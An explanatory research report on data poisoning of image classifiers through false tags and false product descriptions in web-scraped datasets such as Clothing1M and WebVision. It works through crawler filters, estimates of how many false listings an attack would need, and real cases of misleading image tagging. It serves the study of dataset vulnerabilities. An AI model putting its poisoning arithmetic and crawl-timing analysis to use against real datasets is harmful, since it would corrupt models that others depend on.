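# False image tags and false text descriptions as attacks on labels scraped from the web

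## How text on the web becomes a training label, and what an attacker could want

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one name from a fixed list, such as "shirt" or "raincoat". To train it, developers collect thousands or millions of pictures that already have a name, called a label, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its answers agree with the labels. For many large datasets, the labels come from text that strangers put on the web. The source may be a tag (a keyword that a user attaches to a photograph on a sharing site such as Flickr), the search query that returned the picture, or the surrounding text (the title, description, caption or alt text published with it). A web-scraped label is one that software derives from such text without a person checking the picture.

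Whoever writes the text becomes a labeler, usually without knowing it. A dishonest labeler can attach false tags to pictures so that the crawler, the software that collects them, files them under the wrong class, or can do the same with a false description in the surrounding text. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (Dawson and Polikar, 2021) names both attacks in an appendix, one for each of two widely used datasets, but tests neither.

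Training proceeds in small steps. At each step, the algorithm takes a handful of labelled pictures and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model's answers disagree with the labels. It then adjusts the model's internal settings slightly to lower the loss. The algorithm doesn't check whether the labels match what the pictures show, so if a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", the step moves the model towards answering "dog" for that photograph and for others that resemble it.

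Paying people to label pictures is slow and expensive. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, pointed out that it becomes impractical when there are many classes, or classes that only experts can tell apart. Text on the web costs nothing by comparison. *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018) reports on models trained on billions of Instagram pictures, with hashtags as labels and no cleaning by hand. A simple classifier built on the features of such a model reached 83.6% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 classes. According to *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022), hashtags work because people add them to make a picture searchable, so they tend to describe something in it. But some hashtags, such as #repost, don't describe the picture, and people leave out many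 tags that would be true.

The two datasets that Dawson and Polikar singled out both take their labels from the web. Clothing1M holds a million pictures from fashion retailers' websites in 14 classes, with labels taken from the words around each picture. WebVision holds about 2.4 million pictures in 1,000 classes, each labelled with the query that found it on Flickr or Google.

Wrong labels in a training set are usually called label noise, whatever their cause, and labels scraped from the web have a lot of it. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) puts the share of wrong labels in the Clothing1M dataset at about 38.5%. The field of noisy-label learning develops training methods that tolerate or correct such errors, but most of this research treats them as accidental.

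### Kinds of wrong label

Researchers describe accidental errors with a few standard models, and a toy dataset of cats, dogs and rabbits is enough to show them.

Under symmetric noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. In the notation of *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026), with $K$ classes and a noise rate $\eta$, a label stays correct with probability $1-\eta$ and changes to each wrong class with probability $\eta/(K-1)$. With three classes and a 10% noise rate, the label on a cat picture has a 90% chance of staying "cat" and a 5% chance each of becoming "dog" or "rabbit".

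Asymmetric noise depends on the true class. For example, one cat in ten might be labeled "dog" while rabbits keep their correct labels. Experimenters usually build it from pairs of classes that people confuse, such as horse and deer. A transition matrix, a table with one row for each true class and one column for each label, completely describes both symmetric and asymmetric noise.

With instance-dependent noise, the chance of error depends on the individual picture, so no such table can describe it. A sharp portrait of a cat might get the wrong label once in a hundred times, and a blurred picture of a cat at dusk four times in ten. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) explains that hard, ambiguous or degraded pictures are naturally mislabeled more often.

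Web data can also include pictures that belong to none of the classes, such as a teapot labelled "cat". *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) calls this open-set noise. These errors seem to do less damage. When Rolnick and colleagues added mislabelled pictures to CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, performance fell only about half as much if the added pictures came from a related dataset as it did if they came from CIFAR-10 itself.

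Adversarial label noise consists of wrong labels chosen by someone who wants the trained model to fail. Dawson and Polikar formalize this as an adversary who estimates how likely each class is for a picture, then submits the second most likely. An adversary who judges a picture 80% likely to be a cat, 15% a dog and 5% a rabbit labels it "dog". This rule picks the error that is easiest to confuse with the truth, but an adversary who misjudges the picture may supply the correct label by accident. The rule also chooses each wrong label to suit the individual picture, whereas an attacker with a particular goal would keep pushing the labels in one direction.

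### Why the direction of the errors matters

Suppose the toy dataset has 1,000 pictures of each animal, and 300 of the cats are black. In every row below, 300 of the 3,000 labels are wrong, so the noise rate is always 10%.

| Where the 300 wrong labels fall | Labels on all 1,000 cats | Labels on the 300 black cats |
|---|---|---|
| At random over the whole dataset | 900 cat, 50 dog, 50 rabbit | about 270 cat, 15 dog, 15 rabbit |
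| On cats only, always "dog" | 700 cat, 300 dog | about 210 cat, 90 dog |
| On black cats only, always "dog" | 700 cat, 300 dog | 300 dog |

A model trained to match its labels on average tends to learn the most common label for each kind of picture. Random errors do little to change which label that is. Some cats are labelled "dog" and some "rabbit", but "cat" still outnumbers each wrong label eighteen to one. If the errors all label cats as dogs, the ratio of "cat" to "dog" falls to seven to three. If they are also concentrated on one recognisable kind of cat, such as black cats, "cat" is no longer the most common label for that kind. The model then learns that black cats are dogs, though it may remain good at everything else.

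Experiments support the view that random label errors do little harm. Rolnick and colleagues added randomly labelled examples to clean datasets and trained ordinary networks on the mixture. Accuracy stayed above 90% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 100 random labels for every clean one, and above 85% on CIFAR-10 with ten for every clean one. They explain that the noisy labels roughly cancel out, leaving a small signal from the correct ones. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) adds theoretical support, but only for symmetric noise.

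Rolnick and colleagues then gradually made one wrong label more common than the others, still using MNIST with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. Accuracy held up until that label was nearly as common as the right one. It made little difference whether the favoured wrong digit looked like the true one, though lookalikes did slightly less harm. This fits poorly with *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026), which attributes the difficulty of asymmetric noise to visually plausible wrong labels. The digit experiment suggests that much of the difficulty comes from concentrating the errors in one class, which an attacker can arrange.

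All of these results assume that nobody corrupts the labels on purpose. Rolnick and colleagues state this openly. They model bad labels as a random process because, for data gathered from the environment, "antagonism is not to be expected in the noisy annotation process". False tagging puts that assumption in doubt for text on the open web.

### What an attacker could want

Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data to change its behaviour. NIST, the US standards agency, classifies it by the attacker's goal (NIST, 2025).

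The crudest aim is to lower overall accuracy until the model is useless. An attacker can try this by flipping labels, with no knowledge of the model, but NIST warns that they may have to flip the labels on a large percentage of the training data. A developer who monitors accuracy will also normally notice the drop.

Targeted poisoning changes the prediction for particular images or one class while overall accuracy stays normal, so the usual accuracy checks are of little help. The black cats are one example. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives a more worrying one, a face recognition system that mistakes one chosen person for somebody else. NIST calls these attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

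A backdoor is a learned response to a trigger pattern, such as a small coloured square in the corner of a picture. The attacker puts the pattern on training pictures that carry a label of the attacker's choosing, and the trained model then gives that label whenever the pattern appears. The model behaves normally on ordinary pictures, which is why *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) measures the attack's success rate separately from accuracy. The attacker must also get the trigger into the pictures that the finished model receives.

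### What an outsider controls

The attacker considered here can publish pictures and write the text that goes with them, but has no access to the developer's computers. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on a billion scraped Instagram pictures and notes that anyone who can upload data can control a portion of such a dataset. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker controls. Research on poisoning has conventionally assumed a rate of 1%, but the attack in that paper, which poisoned unlabeled pictures, often worked at 0.1%. In a dataset the size of WebVision, those rates correspond to 24,000 and 2,400 pictures.

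The outsider has no control over anything else, including which pages the crawler visits, how the developer filters the results and how the training runs, and may learn of the dataset only after its release. The 300 errors in the toy example replaced correct labels, but an outsider cannot alter other people's labels and can only add pictures to the correctly labelled ones. If the dataset has 1,000 correctly labelled cats, the attacker needs 1,000 extra cats marked "dog" to match them, a poisoning rate of 25%. In a dataset with 1,000 classes of that size, the same 1,000 pictures are about 0.1% of the total. An attacker who cares only about black cats needs just 300 pictures. By this arithmetic, narrow targets in datasets with many classes are easier to attack, although real networks do not count votes this neatly.

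### Dirty labels and clean labels

Poisoning is dirty-label when the label visibly does not fit the picture and clean-label when it appears to fit. Shafahi and colleagues introduced the clean-label kind because most earlier attacks gave the attacker some control over labelling, which ruled out datasets that human reviewers check. Their method starts from a target picture $t$, say a fish that the model should take for a dog, and an ordinary picture $b$ of a dog. It then searches for a new picture $x$ that makes

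$$\|f(x)-f(t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

as small as possible, where $f$ stands for the features that the network computes from a picture just before it chooses a class. The second term keeps $x$ looking like the dog. The first makes it resemble the fish as far as the network's features go. A reviewer who looks at $x$ labels it "dog", quite properly, and when training makes room for $x$ among the dogs, the fish can end up on the dog side as well.

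One such picture was enough in all 1,099 trials when Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network to separate dogs from fish. Average accuracy on other pictures dropped by just 0.2%. When they retrained every layer, the attack needed about 50 poisoned pictures to succeed up to 60% of the time. They imagined an attacker who leaves the pictures on the web and waits for a scraper to collect them. But the attacker has to know the model and its parameters to compute $f$.

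An attacker who controls the label needs none of this. Shafahi and colleagues note briefly that such an attacker can add the target picture to the training data with the wrong label, and the model will learn that label by overfitting. NIST agrees that flipping labels is effective for targeted poisoning, and says this is why researchers mostly study the clean-label setting.

When labels are scraped from the web, no one reviews uploads before they enter the dataset, and software assigns the labels using the uploader's own words. False tags and descriptions are therefore dirty-label attacks, which are easy because they require no optimisation or knowledge of the model. Their weakness is that anyone who looks at the picture can see that the label is wrong, but this may not arouse much suspicion in a dataset where more than a third of the labels are already wrong.

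The uploader still has only partial control over the label, because the uploader's words must pass through a keyword rule or a search engine before they become one. NIST's scheme separates attackers who control the label from those who do not, and an uploader falls somewhere between.

### The 2021 statement and its successors

Dawson and Polikar raise the idea briefly in an appendix. Their paper is about labelers who submit labels directly, as on a crowdsourcing platform, and their experiments simulated such labelers on images of digits. They explain that they did not use Clothing1M or WebVision because neither dataset records who supplied which label, and their procedure needed correct labels to start from. They acknowledge that their simulated attacks do not carry over directly to labels taken from surrounding text, but note that Clothing1M's method is still open to "false descriptions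 in the text surrounding each image" and WebVision's to "adversarial false tagging attacks". They give each attack one sentence and leave it to future work. They infer these weaknesses from how the datasets were made, and do not estimate how many false texts an attack would need or how many would survive the crawl.

Later work turned to defences that use the labeler's identity, and *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (2022) applies this idea to backdoors. Dawson's doctoral dissertation, *A General Model for Noisy Labels in Machine Learning* (2023), extends the account of labelers who err in different ways and reports experiments under extreme and adversarial noise, but its abstract does not mention tags or surrounding text. *Labeler-Dependent Noise with Adversarial Awareness* (Del Tufo, Dawson and Polikar, 2025) appeared at the International Joint Conference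 on Neural Networks in Rome. Its title is identical to the 2021 paper's subtitle. The public listing has no abstract, so it is unconfirmed whether the eight-page paper tests either attack.

Two arXiv searches found no study that tries false tags or false descriptions on Clothing1M or WebVision. This is weak evidence that no such study exists, but it is consistent with the lack of an obvious follow-up to the 2021 remarks.

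The closest experiment the searches found is in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). It tested a different kind of model, CLIP, which is trained on pictures paired with captions, so that the caption serves as the label. The researchers worked on their own copy of a dataset of some 400 million pairs. For each of ten pictures, they chose a wrong class, found 1,000 captions naming that class, and replaced the pictures paired with those captions with the chosen one. The trained model gave the wrong class for 60% of the ten pictures. A false description would also pair a picture with words that do not fit it, but a false tagger would write the words, whereas the attacker in the paper buys expired web addresses and swaps the pictures behind other people's captions.

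## What the construction of Clothing1M and WebVision leaves open to outsiders

Dawson and Polikar inferred their two attacks from how researchers had collected Clothing1M and WebVision. The teams that built the datasets published each step, so readers can follow an outsider's picture from upload to training set and see what could stop it.

### Clothing1M

Xiao, Xia and colleagues built a dataset to test a method for correcting wrong labels, because no public dataset had both real mistakes and correct labels to compare them with (*Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification*, 2015). They crawled several online shopping websites for pictures of clothes and saved the text sellers had written about each product. They then defined 14 classes. Some are easy to tell apart, such as dresses, suits and underwear, and others overlap, such as knitwear and sweaters, or jackets, windbreakers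 and down coats.

Software labelled the pictures by searching their text for keywords. If the text contained keywords for only one class, the software labelled the picture with that class. Otherwise the researchers threw the picture away "to reduce ambiguity". Under this rule, a picture with the text "jacket with matching vest" is thrown away. A picture with the text "warm winter jacket" is labelled a jacket, even if it shows a dress, because the software never examines the picture itself.

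The rule does stop one kind of false description. If a seller lists ten garments hoping to appear in more searches, the rule excludes the picture. But if an attacker names a single wrong garment, the picture stays in, and at this step its label depends only on the attacker's words.

People then corrected the labels on 72,409 of the pictures. Xiao and colleagues set aside 14,313 of these for tuning models and 10,526 for testing them, and kept 47,570 as a clean subset for training. Another million pictures kept their keyword labels. To keep the test fair, the researchers also removed any training picture that was nearly identical to one in the tuning or test sets. This filter compares pictures and ignores their text, so it would catch a falsely described picture only by coincidence. Xiao and colleagues mention no search for duplicates within the training set, so several copies of one false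 listing could all have stayed in.

"Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification", which introduced Clothing1M, reports that 61.54% of the keyword labels matched the corrected ones. It attributes the errors to sellers who use the wrong word for similar clothes, text that doesn't belong to its picture, and mistakes by the software that turns text into labels. It does not consider sellers who write false descriptions on purpose.

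Dawson and Polikar incorrectly state in their appendix that the labels came from "frequency analysis of the text surrounding each image" and that the amount of label noise is unknown. The actual keyword rule is easier to exploit than frequency analysis, because one false keyword is enough as long as the text mentions no other class. If software instead chose the class with the most mentions, a false keyword would have to appear more often than any honest ones.

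The noise level of Clothing1M has been public since 2015, and later researchers rely on it. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (2025) gives its algorithm the figure of 38% because the algorithm estimated the noise poorly. *TrustNet* (2020) reports 41%, an average over the 14 classes that weights rare and common classes equally. Averaging the class accuracies that Xiao and colleagues published gives the same 41%.

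Dawson and Polikar still could not have run their simulation on the dataset, because nobody knows which of the million unchecked labels are wrong.

### Which false labels would look ordinary

Xiao and colleagues also published a confusion matrix, which shows how often each kind of garment received each label. Some mistakes are so common that nobody would notice one more. The table below lists six of them.

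| True class | Share labelled correctly | Most common wrong label | Extra false labels needed to draw level, per million pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweater | 11% | Knitwear (62%) | None, already ahead |
| Knitwear | 42% | Sweater (26%) | About 6,100 |
| Jacket | 51% | Windbreaker (26%) | About 7,800 |
| Vest | 46% | Dress (27%) | About 13,000 |
| Windbreaker | 56% | Down coat (20%) | About 21,000 |
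| Chiffon | 46% | Shirt (20%) | About 28,000 |

The last column uses the same counting as the toy example of cats and dogs. Vests make up 7% of the checked pictures, which would be 70,000 in a million. Sellers' text labels 46% of them "vest" and 27% "dress", so an attacker would need to add about 13,000 pictures of vests described as dresses to make the two labels equally common. The calculation assumes the unchecked pictures contain the same mix of garments as the checked ones.

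Honest labelling mistakes help an attacker in two ways. They make false labels harder to spot, since a reviewer who finds a vest labelled "dress" has seen thousands like it, and they reduce the number of false listings the attacker has to add. Shawls offer much less of this help. Their labels are 92% correct, so no single wrong label can cover more than 8% of them, and an attacker would need over 60,000 false listings to make a wrong label as common as the correct one.

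But the easiest errors to add are also the least useful to an attacker. A model that confuses sweaters with knitwear has probably already learned to do so from honest sellers' mistakes. Existing mistakes would do little to hide a more damaging attack, such as one meant to get shawls classified as underwear.

An attacker who targets one recognisable style within a class might also go unnoticed. Xiao and colleagues found that mislabelled pictures often look alike, and show a group of similar hoodies that sellers had called windbreakers or jackets. They suggest that each seller has naming habits, which would produce clusters of the same error on similar clothes. A targeted attack would leave the same kind of cluster, so finding one in Clothing1M would not by itself be evidence of an attack.

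### WebVision

In WebVision, the uploader's text can affect an image's label only through a search engine. Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *WebVision Database*, took their 1,000 classes from the ImageNet benchmark, which defines each class by a synset, a set of words or phrases with the same meaning. They ran each word or phrase as a separate query, 1,631 in all, on Flickr and Google Image Search, and gave each picture the class of the query that found it. They also saved the titles, descriptions and Flickr tags but did not use them to assign labels.

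One Flickr picture in the dataset came from the query "brambling", the name of a small finch. Its title is "Brambling", and its tags are "Brambling" and the bird's Latin name. If the search looks only at text, a photograph of a sparrow with the same title and tags would match the query just as well.

On Flickr, false text may well bring a photograph into the search results. *FINAL Flickr Documentation* (2022), a copy of the site's instructions for programmers, describes a free text search that returns photographs whose title, description or tags contain the query's words. But it describes the service as it was five years after the WebVision crawl, and Li and colleagues say only that they used Flickr's text-based search. They don't report how the results were sorted, although Flickr offers several orders, including date and relevance.

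Google's search is harder to mislead with text alone. Google tells website owners that it works out the subject of a picture from computer vision, the alt text and the content of the page, including captions and titles. It also warns that it may treat a site that stuffs alt text with keywords as spam. If the search worked in a similar way in 2017, a picture of a sparrow on a page about bramblings might have ranked lower than it would have on text alone. Flickr, the more exposed source, supplied 60% of the final training set.

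Li and colleagues applied the following filters.

| Filter | What it removed or changed | What it would do to a falsely tagged picture |
|---|---|---|
| Revision of ambiguous queries | "Crane" became "crane bird" for one class and "crane truck" and "crane tower" for another | Nothing, if the false tags match the revised query |
| Limit on Flickr results | Everything after the first 2,000 pictures for each query | Exclude it if it ranks too low |
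| Minimum size on Flickr | Pictures with a short side under 500 pixels | Nothing, if it is an ordinary photograph |
| Check of Google links | Links that no longer worked | Nothing, while the page stays online |
| Removal of near-duplicates | The 5,000 training pictures closest to those in the validation and test sets | Nothing, unless it resembles one of those pictures |

*WebVision Challenge* (2017), a shorter paper by largely the same team, adds that the researchers dropped some ambiguous terms. For instance, they removed "loggerhead" from the turtle class because it is also the name of a bird. To find near-duplicates, they shrank each picture to 128 by 128 pixels, summarised it in 500 numbers and measured the distance between each training picture and each validation or test picture.

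The researchers took as many pictures from Google as they could get, usually 600 to 1,000 per query. After the size and link filters, they had 1.6 million pictures from Flickr and 1.1 million from Google. They then set some aside for checking and removed near-duplicates, which left 1,459,125 pictures from Flickr and 980,449 from Google for training, or 2,439,574 in total.

None of these filters compares a picture with its label. People made that comparison only to build the validation and test sets, and the training set had no human annotation. For the validation and test sets, the researchers drew 200 pictures at random from each class and asked three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, whether each label was correct. They accepted a picture if at least two of the three workers said yes.

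The votes also show how noisy the crawl was, so Dawson and Polikar are also mistaken about WebVision when they call its noise level unknown. The workers accepted 66% of the 200,000 pictures in the first round. All three workers rejected about 20%, and the remaining 14% or so received a single vote. The number of acceptable pictures per class ranged from 199 out of 200 for "tractor" to 24 for "lighter, light, igniter, ignitor". The word "light" probably explains the low count, since photographers also use it for sunsets and street lamps.

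An attacker could exploit a very noisy class such as "lighter" by filing pictures of lighters under another class. If the "lighter" class is of average size, only about 290 of its pictures show lighters, so the attacker would need about 290 mislabelled pictures to equal them in number. Slipping a false picture into the "lighter" class would be easy to hide but would achieve little by itself. To make a model call tractors lighters, the attacker would have to add more tractor pictures to "lighter" than there are correctly labelled tractors, and an average-sized class as clean as "tractor" has more than 2,400 of those.

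### Two worked examples

Suppose an attacker uploads 100 falsely tagged photographs to Flickr, and a WebVision-style crawler collects all of them among its 2,000 results for one query. They make up 5% of those results. If the class has only that one query, adding 600 to 1,000 pictures from Google lowers their share of the class to between 3.3% and 3.8%. The 100 photographs make up about 0.004% of a dataset the size of WebVision.

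False photographs could make up a larger share after filtering. Li and colleagues kept 1.6 million Flickr pictures from 1,631 queries, an average of about 980 per query, because some queries had fewer than 2,000 results and some results were too small. If 100 of those 980 were false, they would be about 10% of that query's Flickr pictures. The smallest WebVision class has about 300 pictures from both sites, and adding 100 false ones to a class of that size would make a quarter of it false.

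For the example to work, several things must go right for the attacker:

- The photographs are public, and Flickr's search includes them in its results for the query.
- They rank among the first 2,000, if the query has more matches than that. A common word such as "tractor" may have far more. A rare bird may have fewer, and then every matching photograph gets in.
- Each one is at least 500 pixels on its short side.
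- Neither Flickr nor its users remove the photographs or correct the tags before the crawl.

A spot check would probably miss the attacker's pictures. A random sample of 200 pictures from the class would include about seven of them, but in an average WebVision class, the workers rejected 68 out of 200 even with no attacker involved.

100 photographs are too few to redefine a whole class. An average WebVision class has about 2,440 training pictures, of which roughly 1,600 are correct. The attacker could outnumber the correct labels only for a recognisable variety that makes up about a twentieth of the correct pictures, or 80, like the black cats in the toy example.

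The second example concerns false descriptions. A million pictures divided among 14 classes gives an average of 71,429 for each class in Clothing1M. If an attacker's listings came on top of these, the number $x$ needed to make up 1% of the enlarged class would satisfy

$$\frac{x}{71{,}429+x}=0.01,$$

which gives $x\approx 722$. If the researchers stopped collecting at a million pictures, so that false listings displaced honest ones, the answer would be 714. Either number is about 0.07% of the whole dataset.

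The calculation counts one picture for each listing. Product pages often have several, and five per page would reduce the number of false listings needed to about 144. The calculation also assumes that the crawler finds the listings on the shopping site, that each description contains keywords only for the wrong class, and that the site leaves the listings up. Opening accounts and posting hundreds of products might be harder on some sites than on others, and Xiao and colleagues don't name the sites they used.

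The average also hides large differences between classes. *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification* (2020) describes Clothing1M as "greatly imbalanced". The confusion matrix implies that fewer than 2% of the labels are "sweater", because sellers call most sweaters knitwear. That would be under 20,000 pictures in a million, so at most about 200 false listings would be enough to make up 1% of the class.

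Even 722 false listings would raise the measured error rate of an average class only from 38.5% to 39.1%, because the class already has about 27,500 wrong labels. Overturning the label for one of the garments in the table above would take at least 6,100, unless honest mistakes have already overturned it. Like the Flickr photographs, the false listings could plausibly matter only against a narrow target, such as one style of jacket with a few hundred correctly labelled pictures.

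These are counts of false labels that could enter a dataset. Experiments are needed to tell whether a model trained on it would make the mistake the attacker wants, because the documentation cannot show this. Both teams trained models on their data and got good results despite the noise, but nobody had chosen those errors to cause a particular failure. The counts also do not account for how a network learns. It might discount a small cluster of odd labels or memorise them.

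### When an attacker could act

Nobody can poison the existing version of WebVision by tagging photographs now, because ETH Zurich (2017) distributes the dataset as archives of stored pictures and labels. If a Flickr user edits a tag today, the archived copy stays the same. The university released the original training pictures on 4 April 2017. Each archive has a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, so anyone who downloads it can detect a later change.

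This protection depends on storing the pictures. Image–text datasets that consist only of captions and web addresses lack it because each user downloads the pictures afresh, which makes the attack with expired addresses possible. When the pictures are stored, an attacker has to put false text online before the crawl. But if someone tagged photographs falsely in 2016 and the crawler collected them, the false labels remain in every stored copy, even if the uploader has since corrected the tags.

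The threat is therefore to later crawls and to new datasets built by the same methods. One such crawl has already produced ETH Zurich's *WebVision Dataset 2.0*, which again takes its pictures from Flickr and Google and has 16 million training images in 5,000 classes. Researchers also continue to release new clothing datasets, including one released with *Automatic Dataset Construction (ADC)* (2024).

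An attacker who wants to reach a future dataset must guess what its crawler will search for. This would not have been hard for WebVision 2.0. Its 5,000 classes include the 1,000 from the first version, which Li and colleagues released with a complete list of its queries. The other 4,000 are the ImageNet synsets with the most pictures, so their names were public too. The date of a crawl is harder to predict, but false tags posted early will still be online when it happens unless someone removes them.

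## False tagging and misleading descriptions observed on real sites

People publish false text with pictures, usually for reasons unrelated to machine learning. The best-known case involves Google's image search, which supplied two fifths of WebVision's training pictures.

### The 2020 Google Images case

On Friday 25 September 2020, people began sharing the results of a Google image search for "Jewish baby strollers". The search returned rows of portable ovens, an allusion to the Holocaust. The fullest account is *A Google search for ‘Jewish baby strollers’ yields anti-Semitic images*, from the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, a news service. The same memes appeared on Bing and DuckDuckGo, according to Search Engine Land's *Antisemitic memes in image results highlight vulnerabilities in search*, and a search for "Jewish bunk beds" produced similar ones.

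It is still unclear who or what caused this. The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies how hate speech spreads online, suspected a coordinated campaign. Its researchers found at least a dozen images posted on the message board 4chan in August and September 2017 that paired ovens on wheels with the phrase. Joel Finkelstein, the institute's director, told JTA that the people posting these images "trick Google into putting that stuff up top".

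But the institute also considered a meme from the same year, a picture of a portable oven with the phrase printed on it in capitals. The meme may have spread from site to site without anyone trying to influence a search engine. Most of the oven pictures in the search described in The Forward's *Search ‘Jewish baby carriage,’ Google will return images of ovens* linked to meme websites, which fits this explanation. A third possibility is an error in the ranking system. The institute's researchers suggested that Google's software had mistaken the oven for a stroller because the two look somewhat alike.

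The 4chan posts show that people deliberately paired the words with the pictures, but not that they wanted to change search results, because the joke works without a search engine. A visual mistake is the least convincing explanation, since Bing's software would have had to make the same mistake, and it doesn't explain the bunk beds.

Later accounts sound more certain than this evidence allows. Search Engine Roundtable (2020), a trade news site, reported as fact that people had made images "optimized for those queries", but gave no evidence of who they were. The title and opening description of AI Incident Database's *Incident 88* call the campaign alleged, but two summaries later in the entry blame antisemitic groups without that qualification. The entry also lists "raid" as a named entity, although JTA uses the word for any coordinated action by trolls.

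The mechanism is clearer than the motive. Google told JTA that its image search systems "largely rely on matching the words" in a query to the words next to pictures on a webpage. For a product that doesn't exist, the closest matches were hateful pages. This matters for WebVision because Google's use of computer vision should make false text less effective, yet in 2020, three years after the WebVision crawl, any computer vision Google used did not keep pictures of ovens out of the results for a stroller search.

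Google did not remove the pictures at first, because it had no policy that covered them. By Sunday, however, most of the pictures in the results came from news reports about the controversy, according to Kerstein in *Google Pledges to Return ‘More Helpful’ Results*. Campaign Against Antisemitism (2020), which had contacted Google about the results, reported on 1 October that the company had since apologised and adjusted its algorithm. The group added that some images of the meme remained, but only from articles condemning it.

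That helped readers more than it would have helped a crawler. Search Engine Land noted that when news sites publish screenshots of the memes, Google indexes those pictures as well. Software that labelled each picture with the query that returned it would still have labelled ovens "stroller", even when the text on the page was accurate.

### Data voids and rare queries

Google blamed a data void. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) uses the term for searches where the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Its simplest example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page was mostly automatically generated pages on topics such as weather and property. Few people wrote about the place and almost nobody searched for it, so a new website with a little search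 optimisation could have reached the front page fairly easily.

The stroller searches show the same effect on a small scale. Memes made up less of the results when more accurately labelled pictures matched the search phrase. Campaign Against Antisemitism noted that a search for "blue baby stroller" returned ordinary products. The Forward found that a search for "Jewish baby carriage" returned historical photographs of Jewish women with strollers among the pictures of ovens.

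Golebiewski and boyd also describe a void that people filled deliberately. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, manipulators used Twitter and Reddit to link the town's name, and then the gunman's, to the left-wing movement Antifa. Within hours they influenced the front page of search results. This is better evidence of intent than the stroller case, but it concerns news, not pictures.

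Unlike "Jewish baby strollers", WebVision's queries named real things that people photograph. But each synonym was a separate query, and some were much rarer than others. "Ignitor" probably matches far fewer photographs than "light", although both queries collected images for the same class. If a rare name has 100 correctly tagged photographs on Flickr, another 100 falsely tagged ones would make up half of that query's results, compared with 5% for a query that returns the full 2,000.

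Misleading a crawler also differs from misleading people in how high a false picture must rank and how many are needed. According to Golebiewski and boyd, fewer than 3% of Bing searches reach the second page of results, so someone trying to mislead people has to get onto the first. WebVision's crawler went much deeper, so a false picture could rank 900th on Flickr and still be collected. But misleading a model may take hundreds of pictures, while one at the top of the page may be enough to mislead a person.

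Golebiewski and boyd describe manipulators leading people to a data void by promoting obscure phrases on talk radio and in Wikipedia entries. This doesn't work on a crawler, which runs the queries its builders chose. An attacker therefore can't invent a phrase with no search results and supply them, as the makers of the stroller meme did, but has to find a real class name with few correctly labeled pictures.

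### How common false tags are

Kennedy, Chang and Kozintsev (2006), in *To Search or To Label?*, downloaded over 38,000 Flickr photographs tagged with the names of 15 New York landmarks and checked by hand whether the tagged landmark was visible. They put a tag's chance of being right at roughly 50/50, though their figures for the 15 landmarks average 43%. The tag "Empire State Building" was right for 18% of photographs and "Metropolitan Museum of Art" for 2%.

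Little of the false tagging observed on real sites looks like spam. Some photographs of basketball games were tagged "Statue of Liberty", which Kennedy and colleagues attribute to people tagging a whole batch of pictures at once. Many other tags were true in a different sense, such as "Empire State Building" on a view from its observation deck. Deliberately false tags could easily go unnoticed among errors like these, but the errors are not evidence that anyone tags pictures falsely on purpose.

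Deliberate abuse is easier to find on BibSonomy, a site where people save and tag web links and academic references. In the proceedings of the *ECML PKDD Discovery Challenge 2008* (2008), a competition to detect spammers, Toine Bogers and Antal van den Bosch describe a copy of the site's data in which people had sorted the accounts by hand. Of 31,715 users, 29,248 (92%) were spammers. They attached an average of 8.2 tags to each post, compared with 3.0 for legitimate users. These figures imply that spammers made about 86% of all posts and attached about 94% of the tags.

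Kater and Jäschke (2016) report in *You Shall Not Pass* that over ten years BibSonomy received more than 150 times as many registrations from spammers as from normal users. Most of the spammers wanted to draw visitors to commercial or dubious websites. The site hides posts from accounts it identifies as spam, so a crawler would have seen much less spam than the registration numbers suggest.

A spam post can have correct tags, as when a casino advertises itself with the tag "casino". The BibSonomy figures show how easily people can produce tags in bulk, but they don't measure how many of the tags were wrong, and they concern links rather than photographs.

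Heuritech's *Why brands are missing 78% of their products on Instagram* describes a study of 1.5 million Instagram posts from April to July 2018, covering 30 fashion brands. Heuritech, which has a commercial interest in the finding, classed an average of 77.5% of what appeared under a brand's hashtag as "pollution". Of the 12 most recent posts tagged #Balenciaga, three showed Balenciaga products, and most of the rest showed products from competitors such as Chanel, Gucci and Nike. Heuritech says that users and vendors borrow the names of fashionable brands to appear in more searches.

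Heuritech sells image recognition as an alternative to hashtags, and it used its own software to identify polluted posts. The software recognises only hundreds of products, so it might wrongly count a post as polluted if it detected a Nike shoe but missed a Balenciaga bag it did not recognise. The exact percentage is therefore not very reliable, though the motive is plausible and the Balenciaga example is easy to understand.

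Commercial spam of this kind would make a poor poisoning attack. Sellers want popular search terms, which also have the most correctly labeled pictures. BibSonomy's spammers reused each of their tags about 190 times on average, while legitimate users reused each of theirs about twice. The mislabeled pictures are also too varied. The false #Balenciaga posts showed at least six other brands, whereas a poisoner would put one kind of picture under one wrong name, preferably a rare name.

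### Sellers' keywords and the Clothing1M rule

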